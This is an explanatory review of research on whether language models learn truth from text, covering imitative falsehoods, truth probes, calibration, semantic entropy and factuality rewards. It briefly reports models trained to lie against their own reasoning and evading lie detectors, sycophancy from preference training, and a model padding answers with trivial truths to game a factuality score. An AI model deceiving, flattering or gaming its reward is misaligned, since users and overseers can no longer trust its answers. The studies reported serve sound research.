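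*Transcendence* (2024) proves that a model can in this way outperform the expert it imitates. In the proof, an expert picks an answer at random with probability ρ and otherwise gives the right one. If there are 100 possible answers and ρ is 0.9, the expert gives the right answer with probability 0.109, including random picks that happen to be right, and each of the 99 wrong answers with probability 0.009. The expert is wrong 89% of the time, but a model that has learned these probabilities is almost always right at a low enough temperature.

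This works only if the errors are spread out. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that when there are many experts, their errors must be uncorrelated. If 70% of writers wrongly named Sydney, lowering the temperature to 0.2 would raise the probability of that answer from 0.70 to 0.99.

Popular medical myths are mistakes of this kind. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimated how often documents in three open collections of pretraining text support disputed medical claims. Some of its results:

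| Disputed link | Dolma | C4 | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy and arthritis | 66% | 95% | 54% |
| Fluoride and cancer | 61% | 75% | 56% |
| Gerson therapy and cancer | 52% | 50% | 57% |
| Vaccines and autism | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Vaccines and microchips | 4% | 4% | 10% |

Following the majority of documents would give the right answer about whether vaccines cause autism, even though about 46,000 documents in Dolma support the claim that they do. It would give the wrong answer about fluoride in all three collections. The share of documents supporting a claim is only a rough guide to a model's probabilities, which also depend on the wording of the question. Some of the C4 figures are also based on only a few dozen documents.

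*TruthfulQA* introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely given the training text. It predicted that larger models would make fewer mistakes caused by poor learning but produce more imitative falsehoods. GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1241 × 123, which is 152,643, is a mistake of the first kind. The paper's 2021 results fitted the prediction. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

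Two features of the test exaggerated the trend. Small models often gave uninformative answers, which counted as truthful. The researchers also chose 437 of the 817 questions after discarding candidates that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. Neither feature fully explains the trend, since larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version and in families other than GPT-3. Larger models did better on plain trivia questions with the same sentence structure.

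Joshi and colleagues cite a 2022 follow-up which found that, as models grow, truthfulness falls and then rises again beyond a certain size. The 2021 result is therefore evidence that models copy popular errors, but not that scale always makes this worse. The questions and answers have also been public for five years, so newer models' scores may partly reflect training on them.

### Scattered and consistent errors

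Repetition cannot help a model identify the right answer when right and wrong answers are equally common. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov tested whether models favour the right answer even then. The corpus contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one.

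In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. A solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15, and the next might contain an unrelated error. In the other version, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem used the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. Krestnikov trained models of four sizes from scratch on each version.

Researchers usually measure such a preference by pairing the right solution with a wrong one and counting how often the model gives the right one a higher probability. This is misleading if an error can take many forms. Suppose a model copies the frequencies in its corpus, where half the solutions are right and the other half are split equally among ten wrong ones. The right solution gets a probability of 0.50 and each wrong one gets 0.05, so the right solution scores higher in every pair, even though the model is as likely to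 give a wrong answer as the right one.

Each problem in Krestnikov's corpus came with only one wrong solution. But a model that has not memorised which slip belongs to which problem will spread its probability over many possible slips, with much the same effect. Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong solution that the program generating the errors could have produced, and calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false_i))

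where the sum runs over all the wrong solutions. A model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many wrong solutions there are.

| Parameters | Random errors: pairs won | Random errors: share | One false rule: share | One false rule: share, equal lengths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
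| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

The largest model favours the right answer over random errors 9 points more often than chance, rather than the 37 points that the pairs suggest. On a second corpus, where right and wrong solutions belonged to different problems, a model of the same size favoured the right solution 59.4% of the time.

The smaller models give some probability to solutions that never occurred in the corpus, and the sum counts all of it as false, so their low shares do not mean that they favour errors. In a related test with no errors in the corpus, where a perfect model would score 100%, the smallest model scored 64% and the largest 99.7%.

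No model favours the right answer when the false solutions all follow one consistent rule. The shares are slightly below 50%, partly because the false solutions are shorter on average and shorter texts tend to be more probable. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the gap from 50% shrank by roughly half.

The first version of the paper explained the effect by compression, arguing that a model with limited capacity should favour one true rule because it takes less information to store than a jumble of errors. The main evidence was that the share of pairs won rose from 47% to 79% when the corpus used two false rules instead of one. The current version withdraws this argument because the increase came from splitting the false probability between two answers. The summed share was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two. In a second test, giving a false rule more constants to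 store did not raise the share either. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that consistent errors lower the share below chance and that models of every size favour the truth.

A newer experiment points to predictability instead. Krestnikov created wrong answers to multiplication problems by adding one of ten fixed offsets to the right answer. The last digit of a number in the problem determined the offset, so a model could learn to predict the wrong answer. Krestnikov compared these with wrong answers picked at random, and scored both against the same list of about 17 possible errors.

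| Wrong answers in the corpus | Share at 474 million parameters | Share at 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Picked at random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| Predictable from one digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| One consistent rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |

Making the errors predictable lowered the share from about 5 points above chance to about 7 below. The 474-million-parameter model still gave the right answer almost twice the probability of the particular wrong answer that the corpus would have used, so the drop does not show that the model favoured the false answers. The low share may reflect less confidence in the right answer. The problems in the two corpora were also not identical, so one set may have been harder to learn.

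There is also an unexplained exception. When a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct, the largest of the original models gave the right answer 55.6% of the time, although the rule was consistent.

How errors are distributed matters even more when they outnumber correct answers. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched the corpus would give correct solutions a 20% share, but the 86-million-parameter model gave them 36%. When the errors all follow one false rule, models favour whichever solution is more common. When the false rule produced 60% of the solutions, the smallest model gave the false solution a higher probability in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90% of pairs. Pairs are a fair test here because each problem has only one wrong solution.

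The splitting that distorts the pairwise test can still help users. If a model divides the probability it gives to false answers among many of them, the right answer may still be the most probable single answer, as with the expert who is wrong 89% of the time. Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write out solutions by always choosing the most probable token. Those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a consistent false rule.

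All of this comes from one author, and almost all of it concerns mathematics. The largest models had about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. Network design may also matter, since a GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters gave the right answer only 51.2% of the time when the errors were random. In a test on Wikipedia, Krestnikov consistently replaced names throughout the corpus, for example changing every "France" to "Japan", and models did not favour the original paragraphs. The matching test with random replacements is uninformative because there were too many possible false paragraphs to list.

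Even so, the results weaken the claim that training on text has the same effect for all falsehoods. They also match the behaviour of the classifier trained on mislabelled motorcycles, whose top answer for clear pictures stayed right when the mistakes were random, but which learned the wrong category when they were consistent. This is a problem for language models because many human falsehoods are consistent. Astrology and fictional worlds, for example, have rules. In *TruthfulQA*, GPT-3 answered one question by saying that all artificial intelligences currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction. To avoid that mistake, a model needs some way of telling fiction from factual reports.

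### Recognising reliable sources

A medical journal and a conspiracy website continue the same opening words differently, so a model can lower its loss by inferring which one a text comes from. Joshi and colleagues suggest that models learn to separate true statements from false ones this way. Reliable sources may share features, such as a formal style or agreement about certain facts. A model could then group these sources into what they call a truthful persona, and apply it to subjects that a particular source never covered in the training data.

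*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* calculates how much a model gains from this in its artificial world, where each text makes two claims. With probability ρ both are true, and otherwise both are picked at random from a very large set. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores the first claim must give the true version of the second a probability of about ρ. Compared with a model that knows which sort of text it is reading, it loses an extra −ln ρ on truthful texts and −ln(1 − ρ) on the others. On average the extra loss is

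H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

This is 0.69 nats if half the texts are truthful, 0.06 if 99% are, and zero if all of them are. Small transformers learned to exploit the difference even when 99% of the texts were truthful. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, but began to separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500. They compared the claim in the text with the one they had stored, and predicted the next fact more confidently when the two matched.

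The gain disappears if the truth of one claim carries no information about the truth of the next. To check whether the truth of claims is related in this way in real text, the researchers used a corpus of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were marked false, and two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, because an entirely accurate article can contain several events marked false. In annotation schemes of this type, an event counts as false if the article presents it as not having happened, such as a strike that workers called off.

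Reliable sources must also have something in common. Joshi and colleagues tested this with invented sources that produced arithmetic equations. Each operator had a right meaning, such as addition, and a wrong one, such as subtraction. In one corpus, some sources nearly always used the right meanings and others the wrong ones. In the other corpus, each source was right about some operators and wrong about others, with little overlap between sources.

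The researchers then tested the trained models on an operator that a particular source had never used in the training data. Models trained on the first corpus predicted that a source that had got the other three operators right would also get the fourth right. Models trained on the second predicted that such a source would get the fourth wrong, because the most similar source in that corpus had done so. Both corpora contained the right meaning of every operator, but only the first gave the models a way to connect the right answers with one another.

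Experiments on a real model give some evidence for a truthful persona. The same researchers trained Alpaca, a small chatbot, on true answers to some of the questions in *TruthfulQA*, and tested it on others about unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 74% of its answers truthful, up from 39%, and human judges rated 58% truthful, up from 32%. Training on false answers lowered the automatic score to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not help, which suggests that the model had learned a general manner of answering rather than new facts. Part of that manner may have been a superficial habit of answering "no", which is often correct in *TruthfulQA*.

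Recognising the source can also make a model less truthful. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* tested Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and found that the right answer to a question was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones. A text that has been wrong twice may well be wrong again, so a model trained to predict text learns to continue unreliable writing with more false statements.

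Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that training might teach models to rely more on good sources. Later tests suggest that models do this unevenly. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information from invented sources. The models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media, but repeating a claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model consistently followed the reliable source when sources disagreed. Llama models tended to follow whichever source came first, and GPT-4o often followed the last.

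Those tests put the sources in the prompt. *Believe It or Not* (2025) instead put them in the training text, giving models extra training on invented documents that asserted something false. In one version, each document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the effect of training for egregious claims, but models adopted plausible falsehoods about as strongly as they did without it. Pretraining on a varied corpus may work differently, but few real sources carry such a clear warning.

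### Truth or common belief?

If training on text leads a model to separate true statements from false ones, researchers should be able to find the separation inside the model. While processing a sentence, a model represents it as long lists of numbers called activations. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) recorded the activations of LLaMA-2 models for simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. They averaged the activations for true and false statements separately, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of activations. A program called a probe classifies a new statement by measuring how far the statement's activations lie along that direction.

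A probe is a supervised classifier, trained on statements that the researchers labelled true or false. A probe that worked only on the subject it was trained on would be weak evidence about the model. But in the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified over 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The models seem to represent what true statements on the two subjects have in common, although they were pretrained without truth labels.

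The direction also affects what a model does. Marks and Tegmark prompted the 70-billion-parameter model to label translations as true or false, and added the direction to its activations while it processed false ones. With their best probe trained on statements about cities, this moved the model's output 81% of the way to its output for true statements. Subtracting the direction from the activations for true statements moved the output 95% of the way to that for false ones.

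Critics object that a probe may have found something that only correlates with truth. It might pick out sentences that are likely to appear in text, or claims that people commonly believe. Marks and Tegmark report that the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann showed that earlier probes failed on statements containing "not".

Negated statements test the first possibility. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, so the most likely completion is false. Across a set of negated statements about Spanish words, probability and truth had a correlation of −0.89. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on such sets. The truth probes had therefore detected more than how likely the text was.

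Common belief is harder to rule out. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements and acknowledge that they cannot tell "true" from "commonly believed". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) concludes that probes probably capture the overlap between accepted beliefs and facts. In the artificial world of *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with a given subject, so if nearly every text repeated the same misconception, the mechanism would treat it as true.

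This objection considerably weakens the case for a difference in kind. Common belief matches the facts on most everyday subjects, so a model that represents common belief has a noisy measure of truth, as a classifier trained on ImageNet does.

There is also reason to think that models represent more than a statement's popularity. Hardly anyone has written "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" or its opposite, so a model can't judge such a sentence by how many people have said it. It has to apply a pattern learned from other sentences. But this argument applies only to subjects with rules, not to isolated facts that most writers get wrong.

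Another test uses outdated beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They then tested it on false claims that the person would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. They scaled their probe so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. The training made the model answer convincingly in character but raised the scores of these outdated claims by only 0.05, so the probe was evidently not just tracking what the model would say.

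Even so, the outdated claims scored 0.43 after training, compared with 0.86 for statements that were accepted then and are still true. We would expect a score near the middle if the probe partly reflected how often people had asserted a claim. The score could also reflect the subject matter, since the researchers set the scale with simpler statements. They add that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

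*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* provides the most direct test. On its questions about surprising truths and popular misconceptions, models switched between following truth and following plausibility. These switches can be abrupt. In another test, a model had to solve a subtraction problem after seeing examples whose answers happened to be 1, 2, 3. OLMo 3 32B, an open model, got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion, although its scores on ordinary tests stayed stable. The researchers suggest that general and shallow methods compete for limited capacity in the network, and that recent training text determines which prevails. Larger models followed shallow patterns less often, but had the same trouble on harder tasks.

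Even questions about surprising truths do not fully distinguish a model that tracks truth from one that tracks what people write. People write that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year largely because it is surprising, and articles about popular misconceptions usually correct them. A model could do well on such questions by learning from those texts.

The signal the probes measure is fragile. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that the separation between true and false statements weakens after superficial changes to how a statement is presented, and that the separation depends on how closely the statement resembles the training text. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to state the opposite of what their written reasoning showed they believed. Detectors that read activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models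 that were only prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

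## Does a model trained only on text know how likely it is to be right?

Researchers use probes to look for truth in a model's activations. They can also test its answers by asking many questions and comparing the probability the model gives each answer with how often answers given that probability are right. If nothing in a language model's training relates to truth, as the difference-in-kind thesis holds, there is no reason to expect these probabilities to match the model's accuracy. The model should give its false answers about as high a probability as its true ones.

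Calibration alone would prove little, because a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated if it rains on 30% of days. The model's probabilities also have to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

### Early tests on multiple-choice questions

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt listed lettered answers for the model to choose from, and the probability it gave each letter served as its confidence in that answer. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. Calibration generally improved with size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

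When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both became much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Comparing a few concrete options is evidently easier than judging whether any of them is right. But the models also did well at judging whether a single proposed answer was true or false. The largest was well calibrated on this task except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

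The models had more trouble judging their own answers, perhaps because a model tends to produce answers that it already rates as plausible. Without examples, they typically put the probability that an answer was true close to 50%. With 20 examples in the prompt, the probabilities became reasonably well calibrated, and answers rated above 50% were right much more often than answers overall. The examples included correct verdicts, so they supplied a few truth labels. Adding them mainly improved calibration and did less to help the models tell right answers from wrong ones.

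Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. Given one trivia question that the largest model could usually answer and one that it couldn't, this predictor ranked the two correctly 86% of the time. On a story-completion task, it scored only 61%, where guessing would give 50%. Training on several tasks, including this one, raised that score to 85%. These results are weaker evidence against the thesis, because the predictor learned from answers the researchers had marked right or wrong.

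Kalai and colleagues base their point that GPT-4 became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning on plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Yet post-training also made GPT-4 more truthful, so a model's answers can improve while its calibration gets worse. In the announcement *GPT-4*, OpenAI reported that the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on *TruthfulQA*, but that GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 after training on human feedback.

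Some of the damage to calibration may be easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues found that their own models looked badly calibrated after reinforcement learning, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, that temperature turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on whatever earns the most reward, which can make a model too confident without changing which answers it is more confident about. The researchers warned that more intensive training might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

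The chat format may also contribute. Models trained to follow instructions often begin with "Certainly" or "Sure", so the probabilities of their first tokens carry little information about the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier work had tested these models only in the chat format, so it did not separate the effects of the format from those of the training.

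### Confidence in a meaning

Most questions don't come with lettered options. A model can name Australia's capital by writing "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or a full sentence, and the probability of each version depends partly on its wording. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) address this by measuring semantic confidence. They have the model answer the same question many times, group the answers by meaning and use the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence.

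Suppose a model answers the question about Australia 50 times. Thirty-five answers mean Canberra, 12 mean Sydney and 3 mean Melbourne. Its semantic confidence is 35/50, or 0.70, and the answer counts as right because the largest group matches the answer key. Checking whether 0.70 was an appropriate level of confidence takes many questions. If 200 questions have a semantic confidence of about 0.70, a calibrated model's most common answer should be right for about 140 of them.

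Next-token training never groups answers by meaning, so it is not obvious why a model should be calibrated in this way. Nakkiran and colleagues, who work at Apple, propose an explanation based on the loss. Suppose that a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 0.70. It could lower its average loss by reducing the probability of every answer in the largest group, however worded, and rescaling the rest. If we count only the choice between the largest group and all other answers, the average loss before the change is

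−0.6 ln 0.70 − 0.4 ln 0.30 = 0.696 nats

and after the confidence falls to 0.60 it is

−0.6 ln 0.60 − 0.4 ln 0.40 = 0.673 nats

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. This condition is finer than the single threshold behind the calibration term in Kalai and colleagues' error bound, because the adjustment can differ at each level of confidence.

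The next step assumes that pretraining makes every improvement the network could easily learn. This assumption doesn't require training to find the best possible model. Earlier theoretical work supports a related but weaker claim.

Whether this particular improvement is easy to learn depends on how early the model can foresee its own answer, because it writes one token at a time. To make the adjustment, it must multiply the probability of each possible next token by

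1 + (e^τ − 1) · g

and then rescale. Here g is the probability that the answer will end up in the largest group if the model continues with that token, and e^τ is the factor by which the adjustment changes the probability of answers in that group. Lowering 0.70 to 0.60 requires a factor of about 0.64. If the first token is "Canberra", g is 1, and the token's probability falls by about 14% after rescaling. If the first token is "Sydney", g is 0, and its probability rises by a third. If the first token is "The", and 70% of the sentences that begin this way go on to name Canberra, its probability should not change at all.

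The network therefore needs a good estimate of g before it writes anything. It has to predict its own answer, but not whether that answer is right. Information about right answers enters through the loss, because the text the model is trained to predict contains them.

### Where the calibration holds

Nakkiran and colleagues used this theory to predict that base models would be calibrated when they answer directly. They expected that post-training could break the calibration if it uses a loss other than cross-entropy. Step-by-step reasoning could break it too, since a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

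They tested these predictions on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. The questions came from four collections: school mathematics, mathematics mostly at competition level, trivia, and factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. Each prompt contained five examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, with step-by-step reasoning. They sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1 and used another language model to group the answers by meaning where text matching wasn't enough. They ran more than 650 evaluations in all.

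Only base models that answered briefly or in a sentence were reliably well calibrated. The table shows some calibration errors on competition-level mathematics. An error of 0.02 means that confidence and accuracy differ by about 2 percentage points on average.

| Model | Base, brief | Base, sentence | Base, step by step | Tuned, brief | Tuned, sentence | Tuned, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
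| Qwen3 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.019 | 0.043 | 0.086 | 0.527 | 0.209 | 0.090 |

The figures above 0.9 are suspiciously high. An overconfident model can have an error that large only if it gives nearly the same answer every time and is almost always wrong. Qwen models sometimes reasoned at length even when asked for a single word, and the researchers discarded those responses, so the ones that remained may have been unusual. The Mixtral row shows the same pattern to a lesser degree.

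Comparing three related models helps separate the effects of different kinds of post-training. The first was the base model Mistral 7B. The second was trained further on demonstrations, with the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining. The third also went through direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The third model was badly calibrated, while the first two were better. In their ICLR 2026 abstract, Nakkiran and colleagues blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, but this comparison suggests that the loss matters more than whether the training data consist of instructions.

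Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident in mathematics. Suppose that 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The most common answer is right, but the model's confidence, measured as the share of attempts that gave that answer, is only 0.60. If every problem in a test went this way, the model would score 100% with an average confidence of 60%. Such poor calibration is little evidence that the model's answers are unrelated to the truth.

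To test the proposed mechanism more directly, the researchers gave base models a small add-on and trained it to predict, from the question alone, which answers the model would give and how often. They tested five Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics, using three answer styles. Where the add-on predicted the model's answers well, the model was also well calibrated. The models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step, as was the smallest model when it answered in sentences. Neither the add-on's training nor the measure of its success used the right answers, yet the results helped to predict how well confidence would match accuracy. But there were only 15 cases, all from one family of models and one set of questions.

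Among base models that answered directly, calibration had no visible relation to accuracy. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, although they got many more questions wrong. Earlier multiple-choice results had suggested that calibration improves with scale. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), for example, answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at similar confidence. The two kinds of test measure different things, and choosing a letter may require skills that small models lack.

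These findings fit poorly with the thesis, which would lead us to expect better calibration from models trained on right answers. Nakkiran and colleagues note that image classifiers are sometimes severely overconfident, whereas all the base language models they tested were well calibrated when answering directly. They attribute the difference to when developers stop training. Developers of language models stop before the loss on held-out text starts to rise, while developers of classifiers care mostly about accuracy and often continue after the held-out loss has started to rise. On this account, the difference is not explained by whether the training data contains right answers.

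### Calibrated to the text or to the facts?

The theory predicts calibration only to the answers in the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining text is varied enough for a model to behave as if it had trained on questions like those in their tests. The experimental results do not depend on this assumption, because the researchers scored the models against answer keys. Base models were therefore calibrated to the facts on these four sets of questions, to the extent that the keys were correct.

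But quiz questions are a favourable case. People who publish trivia questions usually give the right answers, so when a model divides its answers among several options, the cause is mostly gaps in what it has learned. In the Australian example, the writers themselves disagree. A model perfectly calibrated to that text has a confidence of 0.70 in Canberra. If all questions were like this one, its most common answer would always be right, and it would be badly underconfident about the facts. If 70% of writers instead agreed on a wrong answer to each question, a model perfectly calibrated to their text would have the same confidence, but its most common answer would always be wrong.

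A commenter on the LessWrong post *Are language models good at making predictions* similarly asked why a base model should be well calibrated about the world when it imitates people, who are poorly calibrated. Part of the answer is that semantic confidence does not copy the confidence that writers express. An obituary states a date of birth confidently, but a model that has not learned the date is still uncertain which one the obituary will give. The model's uncertainty is about what the text will say, which is also uncertainty about the facts as long as the text is right.

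Popular misconceptions are the obvious place to expect poor calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues expect results on *TruthfulQA* to differ from those on their own tests, and say that poor calibration there would be consistent with their theory. But Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on *TruthfulQA* when the prompt included the lettered options. Showing a myth next to its correction may make the question look like a quiz about misconceptions, and training text often contains the right answers to such quizzes. If so, the same model could be well calibrated about a myth in one format and overconfident about it in another.

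Good calibration on average can also hide such errors. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.70 on each of 1,000 questions. On 100 of them it repeats a popular myth and is always wrong. If it gets 700 of the other 900 right, its overall accuracy is 70%, so a calibration test would not reveal the problem. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that a model can be calibrated on several types of question at once if it can easily tell which type each question is. A model can realistically tell trivia from algebra, but it is much less likely to pick out myths, since recognising a claim as a myth already requires some grasp of what is true.

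### Using disagreement to catch false answers

A well-calibrated model can still make things up. In the birthday example, the model's probabilities clearly distinguish knowledge from guesswork, but both kinds of answer read the same. Asking a model whether it knows something does not reliably reveal the difference either. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it did not know when the same question began by asking whether it knew the answer. In another case, the model said it did not know when asked directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew.

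Semantic entropy avoids this problem by comparing repeated answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described the method in *Nature* in 2024. It uses the same groups as semantic confidence, but takes account of all of them:

entropy = −Σ s_k ln s_k

where s_k is the share of answers in group k. For the 35, 12 and 3 answers about Australia's capital, it is 0.76 nats. If all 50 answers agreed, it would be zero, and if all 50 differed, it would be 3.91. A high value is a warning that the model may be guessing. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai have an entropy of 1.10 nats, the highest possible value for three answers.

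Semantic entropy needs no answer key, but it measures only whether a model's answers agree. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital all 50 times, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if every answer were Canberra. The method can therefore detect scattered guesses, but not a misconception that the model repeats. It can also wrongly flag a correct answer that the model reaches by only a narrow majority, as base models often do when they reason step by step.

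Entropy also depends on how developers train the model and sample from it. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 reduces the entropy of a 70/30 split from 0.61 to 0.07 nats, although the model has learned nothing new. Post-training can also lower entropy, so a threshold that works for a base model may miss many false answers from the chatbot built on it. Repeated sampling also takes a lot of computation. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question in their experiments.

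Long answers are harder still to check, because a single answer may contain many claims, some true and some false. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of long answers to scientific questions, notes that earlier evidence of strong calibration across groups of answers covered only short answers that required a single step. Developers can try to make agreement among a model's answers a better guide to truth. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) tries this by rewarding the model when agreement tracks correctness, but this training requires answers that someone has already checked.

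## What changes when answers are scored for correctness after pretraining?

After pretraining on the Australian corpus, a base model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.30. Suppose developers then ask the model for the capital many times, rewarding every "Canberra" and penalising every "Sydney". Each round makes "Sydney" less likely, however many writers believed it. The difference-in-kind thesis holds that more pretraining cannot remove false statements, but this training differs from pretraining because it scores answers for correctness. Developers of all the leading chatbots use some form of post-training, so the thesis applies to those chatbots only if post-training fails to supply the truth signal that pretraining lacks.

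### Three ways to grade an answer

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and a grader gives each one a number, called the reward. In GRPO, a common method, the model answers the same question several times, and a program calculates the advantage of each answer:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

The program then adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Another term usually limits how far the model moves from its starting point. None of these steps checks whether an answer is true, so whether training favors true answers depends on the grader.

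When developers train on human preferences, the grader is the reward model, which predicts what people prefer. In the usual version, it gives responses A and B the scores s_A and s_B, and the estimated probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The reward model learns by ordinary supervised learning, with people's choices as the recorded answers. If people choose a confident false answer over a cautious true one 70% of the time, the reward model's loss is lowest when it scores the false answer 0.85 higher than the true one. Training against those scores then makes the chatbot more likely to give the false answer. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a review for life scientists, states that training on human feedback induces sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with users.

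But raters also know a great deal. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which preference training reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers. Text often repeats such falsehoods, and an informed rater can recognise them, though few raters would notice a wrong birthday.

Factuality rewards depend less on what raters know, because the grader compares each answer with a reference. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a program searches for the documents most similar to the question and answer. The reward is 1 if this evidence supports everything in the answer and 0 if anything is incorrect. The method is meant to preserve answers such as "I don't know". The reference is still text, so if the search returned the Reddit joke about glue, the grader could reward an answer that repeats it. The advantage over pretraining is that developers can choose which documents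 to trust.

The scoring formula also matters. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, warns against penalising the share of statements that are false. If 2 of 10 statements are false, a model can cut that share from 20% to 10% by adding ten trivial true statements, without correcting either error. The developers instead weight each statement by how much it contributes to the answer.

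Automatic verification replaces the reference documents with a program that compares a number with the answer key, runs tests on code or checks a formal proof. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that the standard reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain.

### One model, several kinds of training

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several of these signals. They started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small, already post-trained chatbot, and trained copies of it further on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They tested the copies on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives the average results when the models had no documents to consult.

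| Further training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Imitating right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Human preferences | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Separate reward for "I don't know" | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The second row fits the thesis poorly, because the training was fully supervised, with right answers as the targets, yet it produced the most false statements. Wei and colleagues suggest that imitating answers a model doesn't know teaches it to go beyond its knowledge. But the training also seems to have done more general damage, because the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 83.0% to 16.3%. The result therefore can't show how much harm comes from imitating unknown facts alone.

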